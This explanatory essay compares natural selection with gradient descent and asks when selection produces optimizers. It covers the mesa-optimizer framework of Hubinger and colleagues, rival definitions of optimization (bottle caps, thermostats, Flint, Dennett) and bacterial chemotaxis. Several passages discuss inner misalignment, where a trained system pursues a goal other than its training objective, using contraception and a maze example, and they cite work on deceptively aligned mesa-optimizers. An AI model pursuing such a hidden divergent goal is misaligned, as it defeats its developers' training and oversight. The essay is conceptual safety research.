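# Why natural selection produced both reflexive and planning organisms, and what this says about gradient descent

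## What is the comparison between evolution and training?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more descendants become more common in a population. It produced bacteria, which find food by following chemical gradients, and wasps, which provision their nests by largely fixed routines. It also produced humans, who can imagine several courses of action and compare their likely results before acting. This range interests writers on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, because modern AI systems are also shaped by their results. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system so that it scores better, and nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Since natural selection produced both reflexes and planning, the comparison raises the question of which of them training will produce, and under what conditions.

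### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, summarize the core of natural selection in four parts: organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' design, designs vary, and some differences in design cause differences in the rate of reproduction. When all four hold, designs that reproduce better become more common. The process involves no foresight. A nerve ending that happens to respond to light helps its bearer slightly and becomes common, later chance changes improve on it, and enough of these steps produce an eye. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, cite an estimate that eyes arose independently from eyeless ancestors more than 40 times. A useless mutation can also spread through a whole population by chance, but chance doesn't tend to assemble parts that work together.

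Reproduction here means more than having offspring. A gene can spread because it helps its bearer reproduce, or because it helps the bearer's relatives, who are likelier than strangers to carry a copy of it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton combined the two routes in 1964 under the name inclusive fitness. *The inclusive fitness controversy* gives his definition as a weighted sum of an organism's effects on reproductive success, with degrees of relatedness as the weights:

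$$\text{inclusive fitness effect} = \sum_j r_j\, e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is how much the organism's behaviour changes individual $j$'s number of offspring, and $r_j$ is the organism's relatedness to $j$, which is 1 for itself and ½ for a full sibling. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring of its own to help a full sibling raise three more. The sum is −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, so selection favours the disposition to help.

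Biologists often also treat organisms as if they were designed to maximize this quantity. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* defends this as a very useful approximation against Fromhage and colleagues, who argue in recent papers that it fails to predict how organisms behave. Even defenders of the approximation keep the qualifier "as if". An organism can look designed for a result without containing anything that represents it.

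### Networks, weights and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. The weights determine what the network does, such as how it labels a picture or which move it plays in a game. A loss function scores the network's outputs on training examples, with a lower score for smaller errors.

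Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the score. At each step it calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In symbols, with $w$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

A toy network with a single weight $w$ shows the arithmetic of gradient descent. The network multiplies its input by $w$, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6. With $w = 1$, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so a step of size 0.05 raises $w$ by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes $w$ to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a real network repeats this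 process with a great many weights at once.

A trained system that acts, such as a robot or a game-playing program, has a policy, which is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. Reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error. The score comes from rewards for the system's actions, and training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A policy can be just a list of responses, or it can include a procedure that predicts the results of several actions and picks the best.

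In gradient descent, the loss depends on the network's output and has no separate term for how the network produced it. Similarly, natural selection acts on a bodily or mental mechanism only through the mechanism's effects on reproduction. Both can be called "selection processes", a convenient term for procedures that shape systems by how well they perform. A commenter on *Optimisation*, a forum post about selection and prediction, objected to this wording because gradient descent keeps no pool of competing candidates and eliminates none.

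### The comparison as Hubinger and colleagues drew it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard statement of the comparison. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A planning algorithm meets this definition because it searches through possible plans and keeps the good ones. Gradient descent also meets it, because it searches through possible weights.

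Whether a system meets the definition depends on what happens inside it, so good results alone are not enough. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system is *optimized* to do from what it *optimizes for*, if it optimizes for anything. A bottle cap holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. Similarly, training reduced an ordinary image classifier's errors, but the classifier need not compare alternatives against any goal when it labels a photograph.

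It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether a system searches among options or follows heuristics, ready-made response rules that compare no alternatives when used. OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, plainly seemed to spectators to be trying to win. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, the paper's first-named author, guessed that the agents consisted largely of heuristics, which training had selected because together they won games. He had not looked inside the agents. He defined optimizers by their internals because two networks, one using search and the other heuristics, can behave identically throughout training and then differently in an unfamiliar situation.

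A base optimizer is the outer process that shapes another system. If that system is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word that the paper uses as the opposite of "meta", so it means one level below rather than one level above. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network when it works by search, not to a smaller agent inside it.

Evolution is the paper's worked example. Natural selection is the base optimizer because, to a first approximation, it selects organisms for their inclusive fitness. Most organisms, including plants, follow heuristics that selection fixed in advance. Human behaviour comes partly from heuristics and partly from goal-directed search in the brain, so human brains are mesa-optimizers. Search also lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers.

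| Role | In evolution | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| What it selects by | Inclusive fitness | Low loss or high reward |
| What it alters | Heritable variants in a population | The weights of a network |
| A product that runs on heuristics | A plant | An ordinary image classifier |
| A product that searches | A human brain | A network that learned to run a planning algorithm |

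Natural selection meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer only in a stretched sense. An engineer writes down a loss function, but inclusive fitness is not written down anywhere in nature. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Their more careful arguments, about which tasks and training methods favour mesa-optimizers, come later in the paper and mostly do not rely on evolution.

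The comparison between evolution and training can serve as an analogy or as an existence proof. An analogy helps a reader understand the terms but proves nothing. An existence proof shows only that something is possible. If the human brain is an optimizer, and natural selection made it, then a process that shapes systems by their results can make an optimizer, but one example can't show how often this happens. The proof also doesn't automatically apply to gradient descent, because a network trained for months differs from a lineage that evolved over billions of years in ways that could matter.

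The comparison assumes that humans are mesa-optimizers, which Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, questioned when he spoke with Hubinger. Filan said he spends much of his life on something like autopilot. He jumps at loud noises, follows his calendar, and when he is hungry reasons only as far as the next meal. Hubinger answered that searching afresh before every movement would take far too much computation, and that a person may run on heuristics most of the time and sometimes use search to revise them. He thought it clear that people at least sometimes search and plan. But he called humans a "relatively non-central" example of mesa-optimization, and warned that it is easy to go wrong by thinking too much about evolution and forgetting that humans are not machine learning models. He still considered the example useful because no other training process is known to have produced a highly intelligent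 system.

### Where the idea came from

The paper's ideas are older than its terms. In 1990, some evolutionary researchers explained behaviour by how it served the individual's fitness, as though organisms were striving to leave descendants. Tooby and Cosmides thought this confused two levels. Evolution contains feedback that looks a little like goal-seeking, and some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, but it doesn't follow that evolution's "goal" is the organism's own. Their 1992 essay described individual organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers, a phrase others have repeated since. On this view, a woman's evolved liking for salt, and how it suited Pleistocene conditions, explains why she salts her eggs, rather than any effect of the salt on her fitness today.

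Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, brought the phrase to a new audience in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). His main example is the taste bud. For thousands of generations, a liking for sugar and fat led people to eat scarce calories. The same mechanism now leads them to eat ice cream because their surroundings have changed and it hasn't. He compares the taste bud to a toaster, which doesn't contain its designer's intelligence and won't reshape itself to fit a whole loaf.

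An "adaptation-executer" can have goals. Tooby and Cosmides allow that some evolved mechanisms work by seeking goals, and say these are most likely proximate goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. A planner is an adaptation-executer whose adaptations include the ability to plan. Calling organisms adaptation-executers therefore means that they don't pursue fitness as such, but leaves open how many of them search for anything.

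On the last day of 2003, Wei Dai asked on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, why people are not faithful servants of their genes, and whether the answer held a lesson for anyone trying to build a friendly machine intelligence. He cited birth control as a way around the desires that evolution had hardwired. He later republished the message in *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI*, where he recalled that it had gone mostly unnoticed and guessed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reinvented the idea around 2016.

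The later encyclopedia article *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, gives the same probable date for *Optimization daemons*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. According to the entry, heavy optimization pressure can "crystallize" a system into an optimizer in its own right, called a daemon of the process that made it. By this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection. The entry also offers a first conjecture that this happens only when the pressure is strong enough and the system is general enough to hold an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues introduced "mesa-optimizer" to replace "daemon", which they thought misleading because its origin in discussions of humans and evolution gave it anthropomorphic overtones.

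### Two claims in one analogy

Writers often use the comparison to claim both that a selection process can produce an optimizer and that the optimizer's goal may differ from what the process selected for. Hubinger and colleagues treat these as two separate safety problems. The first is optimization that the programmers never intended. The second, which they call the inner alignment problem, is a mismatch between a trained system's internal goal and the objective it was trained on.

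Contraception is the usual evidence for the second claim. Scott Alexander gives the popular version in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). Before contraceptives existed, a desire for sex led to children reliably enough that a more exact desire would have added little reproductive advantage. A more exact desire would also have been hard to evolve, since no ancestor had the concept of an allele (a variant of a gene) to aim at. Once reliable contraception arrived, people could satisfy the desire for sex without having children. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example for machines. If a system is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, it will score the same whether it learned to head for doors or for red things. The difference shows only when it meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

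Behaviour that defeats reproduction does not by itself reveal a goal. Alexander imagines an insect that follows the rule "mate with anything that has a red dot on it" and ends up courting the Japanese flag. The rule has misfired, but no search was involved. Contraception is a better example because it takes foresight. Someone who takes a pill every day to prevent a pregnancy months away is comparing futures and choosing the one with fewer descendants. The example therefore depends on the claim that selection can produce optimizers before it can support the claim that an optimizer's goal can differ from the selection criterion. The first claim does not depend on the second, since selection could in principle produce an optimizer whose goal matched the criterion exactly.

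The first claim has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that selection *can* produce an optimizer, and the human case is enough to show this. Alexander argues for the strong form in the same essay, saying that planning helps in so many kinds of situations that we should expect gradient descent to find it eventually. He also concedes that no law makes optimizers work better than creatures of instinct. Hubinger and colleagues were more guarded, writing in 2019 that the conditions under which training finds a mesa-optimizer were very poorly understood. The strong form needs an account of those conditions, and that account must explain why selection produced humans, who plan, but also bacteria and wasps, which don't.

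## Why is a bottle cap not an optimizer, and is a thermostat one?

To explain why selection produced some optimizers, we need a test for what counts as one. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities and scores them against an objective. Other writers judge a system by the difference it makes, by how well it withstands disturbance, or by which way of predicting its behavior works best. These tests give different answers even for objects as simple as a bottle cap and a thermostat. Under a loose test, optimizers are so common that it is no surprise selection produced some, but a strict test may exclude systems that reliably reach their targets by other means.

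### Judging a system by the difference it makes

A simple test compares the world as it is with a world where the system is missing. On this view, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random instead. With $G$ for the quantity and $S$ for the system:

$$G(\text{with } S) \gg G(\text{without } S,\ \text{or with } S \text{ acting at random})$$

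Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, criticized this definition before the 2019 paper appeared. Someone who trains a network might unknowingly produce what the paper would call a mesa-optimizer, and Filan wanted a definition that would let people detect this from the program's code before running it. For the same reason, he rejected defining an optimizer as something whose behaviour people can't usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it nearly maximizes something, since anyone with the source code can work out the behaviour mechanically.

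Filan's first counterexample, the lid of a water bottle, came from Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents. The water will probably evaporate or spill if the lid is missing or has a hole in it. An intact lid makes the water much more likely to stay in, so it passes the test for optimizing the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks this result is wrong because the lid is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

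Filan didn't find the lid a wholly compelling counterexample. A defender of the definition can add that something counts as an optimizer only if calling it one is the simplest way to describe it, a condition that Filan finds in Yudkowsky's version. The lid then doesn't count, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description. The added condition made Filan uncomfortable because it might exclude a poor optimizer that falls short in complicated ways that its source code makes easy to predict, and he thought such a system should surely still count. But he also looked for a counterexample that the condition wouldn't exclude.

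His example is his own liver. A liver is complicated, so no short physical description competes with calling it an optimizer. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die, and his bank balance would be far lower because he would earn nothing. It also does nearly as well as it could, since he could hardly imagine anything else it might do, given how the rest of his body works, that would make him much richer. By the definition, his liver optimizes his bank balance. It seems more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion. Its connection with money is real but indirect, because evolution favoured organs that keep a body running, and people need a running body to earn anything.

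One proposal from readers of Filan's argument was that a system with such a large effect on a quantity need not optimize it, but must be the product of something that does. This suits the cap, whose designer wanted water to stay in bottles. Filan answered that it would also make the Earth's crust the product of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. Another proposal requires an optimizer to sense the thing it affects, to have at least two possible responses, and to respond to what it senses in a way that tends to raise the quantity. A cap senses nothing, and a liver senses the blood but not its owner's bank account, so neither counts as an optimizer, while a thermostat does. It's unclear whether bubbles in boiling water count, because they move towards lower pressure but may not have had the "option" of going anywhere else.

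Filan later noticed that the original definition also excludes some systems that plainly are optimizers. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided against it. She seems responsible for the shooting even though she could not have done otherwise. In Filan's version, he plays Go, choosing his moves by imagining where each would lead. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays very badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, so by the original definition he isn't optimizing for a win, even though he spends the whole game looking for winning moves.

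A commenter on the Go case replied that if Filan wanted his side to win by any means, he should have let Shin play, so perhaps his real goal was to win by himself. But Filan's player doesn't know that Shin is there, and the commenter granted that such mistakes cause trouble for tests based on results. For example, someone who loves paintings might press a button because she has overwhelming evidence that it creates them, when it actually destroys them. An observer using a naive test would conclude that her goal is to destroy paintings. To get her goal right, the observer must either find out what she believes or average over all the situations she might have been in, which requires deciding how likely each situation was.

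These cases support definitions that refer to a system's internal workings, as Filan wanted. He gave gradient ascent (gradient descent reversed, so that it raises a score) as an easy case, because one can see from its rule that each step improves the score a little. In a later review of his bottle-cap argument, he still endorsed it but wrote that he knew of nobody who had developed a mechanistic definition that would let people check whether a system was an optimizer.

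### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that people use "optimizer" for two different clusters of things, both of which produce results that would be very unlikely by chance. Yudkowsky had measured this improbability by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities, and Demski asked what kind of space that was.

Selection, in Demski's sense, repeatedly constructs a candidate, such as one setting of a network's weights, and gets feedback on how good it is. Only the final output matters, and trying one candidate doesn't change how good the others are. The simplest case is a filter that accepts some items and rejects the rest. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats the filtering. Demski's term is broader than selection in biology, since it also covers a chess program's search through possible moves.

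A control system acts along a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, repeatedly senses its target and adjusts its course. It can't fly a second route to see whether that would have gone better, and every adjustment affects what it can do next. The possibilities it "chooses" among are therefore counterfactual. To measure how well it did, an observer has to decide what an unguided missile would have done, and may also have to infer the goal, because a controller can work without representing one.

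Demski arranged five examples by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators and does one job in a predictable way. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it by a fixed rule. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, achieving complicated results in a complex environment, yet no part of it appears to represent a target. A guided missile can add a simple model of the world to track the target, but it probably computes its course from formulas (Demski said he wasn't sure about real missiles). A chess program is also a controller, since it plays one real game in which every move counts, but it uses selection to perform control, choosing each move by examining many possible ones.

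Demski had trouble saying exactly what separates selection from control. Accurate feedback doesn't separate them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and a chess program that judges positions by rough estimates is still searching. A better candidate is whether every step matters or only the end result. Gradient descent can run for millions of steps before the network does anything useful, whereas a missile must stay on course throughout. Yet natural selection, which Demski considers an obvious case of selection, looks more like a process where every step matters. He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. An analyst can treat the chess program as a controller when asking how it fares against a human opponent, and as a selector when studying its search.

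### Why the thermostat fails the 2019 test

An ordinary thermostat meets half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because it explicitly represents its objective as the temperature on the dial. It fails the other half because it never searches. It only makes one comparison and applies one rule. The missile also fails because it doesn't search, even if it models the world and represents its target in that model.

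Demski doubted that the line belonged there. Nobody worries about the goals of bottle caps, he wrote, but the definition that excludes them also excludes much more capable things, such as plants. He thought systems become agent-like before they start to search. A powerful controller could also do severe harm by pushing the world in a direction its designers never wanted, even though it wouldn't work out a plan to deceive them. He argued that people should study both kinds of system, not that the 2019 definition was wrong.

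One of the 2019 paper's authors replied with a reason for the restriction. The author argued that a system that works by search will still pick an output that scores well on its objective when given a very unfamiliar input, whereas a controller seems likelier to stop working altogether. The same author had fairly low confidence in this argument and conceded that a distinction based purely on behaviour would be useful, since behaviour is what does the damage, but said the team had not found one. In a footnote to the paper, Hubinger and colleagues say that their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

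In the same exchange, the paper's author and Demski also disagreed about how much a controller can do without search. The author expected simple controllers to suffice for simple tasks, but would have been somewhat surprised if a rocket could identify a good target for itself and evade countermeasures using formulas alone. Demski thought this possible but "extremely unclear", partly because nobody had defined search well enough to settle it.

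### A thermostat that searches

Suppose a room is at 18 degrees and the target is 20. An ordinary thermostat compares the two numbers and switches the heating on because 18 is below 20. It would do the same at 17 or 19. It does not predict what would happen if the heating stayed off.

A predictive thermostat contains a model of the room, in which each hour of heating adds 1.5 degrees. It simulates three options and scores each forecast by its distance from the target.

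| Hours of heating | Forecast temperature | Distance from 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 1 |

It picks one hour, which has the smallest distance. With $h$ for the hours of heating and $\hat{T}(h)$ for the forecast, the calculation is

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in \{0,1,2\}} |\hat{T}(h) - 20|$$

Unlike the other thermostat, the predictive one searches. It has a set of options, a represented objective and a procedure that compares the options by that objective, so it meets the 2019 definition.

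Searching doesn't necessarily make the predictive thermostat better than the ordinary one. If someone leaves a window open and an hour of heating adds only half a degree, the predictive thermostat will stop at 18.5 degrees, while the ordinary one will keep the heating on. The predictive thermostat could recover by measuring again and making a new plan, but each plan still depends on the model's accuracy. Demski likewise distinguishes how well a system searches within its model from how well it does in the world.

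A formula can also do better than the search. If the room needs 2 more degrees and gains 1.5 an hour, a thermostat that divides 2 by 1.5 will heat for an hour and 20 minutes and, if the model is right, reach exactly 20. It has the same model and target as the searching thermostat, but it compares no alternatives, so it isn't an optimizer by the 2019 definition. In response to Demski, a commenter who works with control systems argued that people resort to search when they can't do control theory. Warming a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't require simulating different patterns of switching the heater on and off, because the best plan is to leave it on until the water is warm enough. Demski answered that search doesn't just make up for ignorance, since it is extremely useful in chess, where the rules are perfectly known and nothing is hidden.

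### Searching the world or a model of it

John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, focused on where the search takes place. In his *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), a route-finding program or a person making a plan optimizes over things in a model, while a thermostat or water flowing downhill optimizes over things in the world. He calls both kinds of process "search", so he uses the word more broadly than Hubinger and colleagues do.

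In his example, someone wants to find the rock in a pile that is closest in mass to a reference weight without exceeding it. With a balance scale, the person can search the pile directly. Say the reference weight is 500 grams and the rocks, in order, are 430, 520 and 480 grams. The first is lighter than the reference, so the person keeps it. The second is heavier and goes back. The third is lighter than the reference but heavier than the first, so it replaces the first. The person never learns what any rock weighs. The person could instead weigh every rock on a measuring scale, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons there, but would then have to find the chosen rock again.

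The algorithm is the same in both cases, so the difference lies in the model's benefits and drawbacks. Wentworth calls a map a "capital investment". The spreadsheet takes work to make, but it can then answer other questions, such as which rocks add up to a given mass, even ones nobody had thought of when the weighing began. It also adds sources of error, since the scale may drift or someone may lose track of which rock is which. Searching the pile directly requires only that the balance work. Similarly, the predictive thermostat could use its model of the room to plan for a target of 22 degrees or work out a cheap overnight schedule, while the ordinary thermostat works without a model and so avoids errors from a wrong one.

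Wentworth presented this as a better account of the difference Demski had in mind, arguing that alternatives that never happened exist only in a model. But the two distinctions don't quite match. Demski counts both natural selection and the chess program as selection, yet natural selection tests real organisms and has no model, so Wentworth's division groups it with the thermostat.

Commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that there was a sharp line between searching a map and searching the physical world, since a spreadsheet or a brain is part of the physical world too. Someone looking for an ice cream stand in a park may glance between a phone map and the path ahead. One commenter thought the two forms of search differed only in degree. Wentworth ended the post by asking how to recognize a map, or a search running on one, inside a physical system. Without an answer, a definition based on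 internal search is hard to apply.

### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint proposed a rival definition that does not mention search. He defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on its slopes illustrates this. His computing example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, it still converges on the answer.

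Flint doesn't divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, so he would consider the thermostat, heater and room together. Whether the room starts at 12 degrees or 18, it ends up near 20. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature dips and then recovers. This counts as optimization, within limits, since every basin of attraction is finite and a weak heater can't keep the room at 20 degrees in an Arctic winter. A capped bottle isn't an optimizer, because if the water spills, nothing about the cap brings it back. A tree is an optimizing system too, although Flint doesn't consider it a goal-directed agent. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer for the Go player with Shin Jinseo behind him, though perhaps only when the opponent is weaker.

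Critics found the definition too broad. The temperature of a metal bar heated at one end will even out, as it would from almost any starting pattern, so the bar counts as an optimizing system with uniform temperature as its target. This depends largely on whether an observer considers that target "small". *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on such definitions, calls these cases "boring optimization" and says that most definitions include any system that settles into a stable state, although people usually care about surprising or impressive optimization. It also mentions the trivial claim that every system optimizes for exactly what it ends up doing. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate that problem with a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

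Flint's definition may also exclude some optimizers. A program can find the lowest point of a suitable curve by solving an equation once, without a series of improving guesses. One critic considered this an obvious optimizer but saw no gradual approach to a target in it. Defenders could answer that the computer running the program still passes through a series of physical states, but the critic replied that the starting states need not include the target, which Flint's definition seems to require.

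Flint's definition and the 2019 definition can therefore each include systems that the other excludes. The ordinary thermostat in its room meets Flint's definition but not the 2019 one, because it doesn't search. A predictive thermostat with a badly wrong model meets the 2019 definition because it searches every time it acts, but it may fail Flint's by never bringing the room close to 20 degrees.

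### Predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached a related question, whether something has beliefs and desires, by asking how best to predict its behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. The design stance assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expects it to act on those beliefs and desires.

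Dennett holds that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this last strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. His examples range from people to much simpler systems. In his descriptions, a chess computer won't take your knight because it "knows" that it would then lose its rook, a clam keeps its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He even describes apple trees as cautious about concluding that spring has come.

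Some writers on AI safety have adapted Dennett's approach, which wasn't about optimizers, to say that a system is an agent, relative to an observer, if treating it as one gives that observer the best predictions. A bottle cap does poorly by this test, because an observer who knows its shape and purpose already knows everything useful about it. Describing a thermostat as having beliefs and desires works, but adds little to the instruction manual. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition, that such a description must capture a pattern a mechanical account would miss. Saying that an animal wants food does this, because the animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A thermostat seems to fail this condition, since one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

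If being an agent depends on what helps an observer, a system might stop being an agent once the observer understands it better. One reader of Filan's bottle-cap argument claimed that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how a system works. Bubbles in a boiling pot grow, divide and travel towards lower pressure much as a bacterium moves towards sugar, but nobody credits them with goals, because everyone knows they are just water vapour. Filan disagreed. He argued that he could fully understand and build a machine that runs UCB, and it would still seem to him an optimization algorithm. UCB is a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, and it favours the option with the highest optimistic estimate. Likewise, the predictive thermostat still compares three forecasts even when we know how it works.

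Dennett's own answer is less extreme than the reader's. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics, as people predict a thermostat. He says they would still be missing something "perfectly objective", namely the patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance can describe. So Dennett and Filan agree that a mechanical explanation doesn't abolish the property in question, but Dennett thinks the property is a pattern in behaviour, while Filan thinks it is a fact about the mechanism.

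The difference matters in unfamiliar situations, which is why Hubinger defined optimizers by their internals. A thermostat could look up heating times in a stored table that lists the same times the predictive thermostat would choose. As long as the table covers every case, the intentional stance fits both devices equally well. But if someone installs a heater twice as powerful and updates the predictive thermostat's model, that device will choose new heating times, while the table will still give the old ones. In discussing Dennett, an AI safety researcher argued that successfully predicting a system's past behaviour by treating it as goal-directed doesn't explain why the prediction should hold in new circumstances. Explaining that requires something more, such as knowledge of how the system works inside.

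Applied to the cap and the two thermostats, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Test | Bottle cap | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity is much higher than if the system were absent or random (the definition Filan attacks) | Optimizer | Optimizer | Optimizer |
| Internal search with a represented objective (the 2019 definition) | Not an optimizer | Not an optimizer | Optimizer |
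| Selection or control (Demski) | Neither | Control | Control with selection inside |
| Search in the world or in a model (Wentworth) | Neither | In the world | In a model |
| Reaches a small target region from many starting points despite disturbance (Flint) | Not an optimizing system | Optimizing system, together with heater and room | The same, if its model is good enough |
| Best predicted through beliefs and desires (Dennett's intentional stance) | No, its design is enough | Yes for Dennett, though the description adds little | Yes |

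## What do bacteria, insects and planning animals compute?

We can open a thermostat to see whether it compares alternatives, but animals are harder to inspect. Biologists know the chemistry of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) well enough to write equations for it, but they have to infer most of what happens inside a wasp or a raven from its behavior.

Four kinds of mechanism could produce an organism's behaviour. A fixed response follows its trigger the same way every time. Feedback control senses a condition and corrects it. Within-lifetime learning changes an animal's responses through its own experience. Planning predicts and compares the consequences of several possible actions. Planning clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, while fixed responses and feedback control don't. Most of the scientific dispute is about animals whose behaviour looks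 like planning but might be learned habit.

### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight long filaments called flagella. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes how the flagella form a bundle when they turn counterclockwise and push the cell in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell "tumbles", turning in place to face a new direction. Without chemical signals, a run lasts about 1 second on average and a tumble about 0.1 seconds. The cell swims at 20 to 60 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, and in a thin liquid a tumble turns it by 68 degrees on average.

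The cell can't choose its new direction, and it can't hold a course for long because random collisions with water molecules may turn it by as much as 90 degrees in 10 seconds. But it can reach food by making runs towards the food longer than runs away from it. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres per second, for 2 seconds when a run happens to lead towards food and 1 second when it leads away. One run of each kind takes it 40 micrometres towards the food and 20 back, a net gain of 20 micrometres in a little over 3 seconds.

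To do this, the cell has to detect whether conditions are improving. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that bacteria can do this by comparing concentrations over time. They suddenly moved *Salmonella* cells from one uniform concentration of an attractive chemical to another. Neither solution had a gradient, yet the cells tumbled when the concentration fell and swam more smoothly when it rose. Comparing concentrations at the front and back of the cell would work badly for a fast swimmer, because it runs into more molecules at the front whichever way it goes.

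Not all bacteria rely on this method. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that some cells crawling over surfaces can sense differences in chemical concentration across space.

Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back *E. coli*'s comparison reaches. They tethered cells in place, exposed them to pulses, steps and ramps of chemicals, and recorded the responses. The past second counted positively, the three seconds before it counted negatively, and the cells responded to the difference. In simplified form:

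$$\text{signal} \approx (\text{average over the past 1 s}) - (\text{average over the previous 3 s})$$

If a cell encounters concentrations of 10, 11, 12 and 13 in successive seconds, the signal is 13 − 11 = 2, and the run tends to continue. If the concentration then stays at 13, the signal falls to zero within a few seconds and the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling, even though there is now more food around it than before.

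### Adaptation as integral feedback

The cell makes this comparison with two chemical processes that run at different speeds, not by storing a list of readings. When receptors on the cell's surface bind an attractant, the activity of an enzyme attached to them quickly falls, and the cell tumbles less. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly adjust the number of small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors. *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* uses a model in which the enzyme CheR adds tags mainly to inactive receptors and CheB removes them mainly from active ones. When activity is too low, the receptors therefore gain tags, which raise it again.

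Let $a$ be the activity, $m$ the methylation level and $l$ the strength of the attractant signal. Because activity settles much faster than methylation, *Maxwell's demon in biochemical signal transduction with feedback loop* approximates the value at which it settles as

$$a = \alpha m - \beta l$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Methylation then changes at a rate $G(a, m)$. According to *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis*, the cell can adapt perfectly only if this rate depends on the activity and not on the methylation level itself. The simplest rule with that property is

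$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -k\,(a - a_0)$$

Here $a_0$ is the resting activity, or setpoint, and $k$ sets the speed of the correction. Methylation stops changing only when $a = a_0$, whatever the concentration outside. Adding up the changes over time gives

$$m(t) = m(0) - k\int_0^t (a - a_0)\,ds$$

so the methylation level is a running total of past errors. Engineers call this integral feedback. A car's cruise control uses the same principle when it keeps opening the throttle on a hill until the car is back at the chosen speed.

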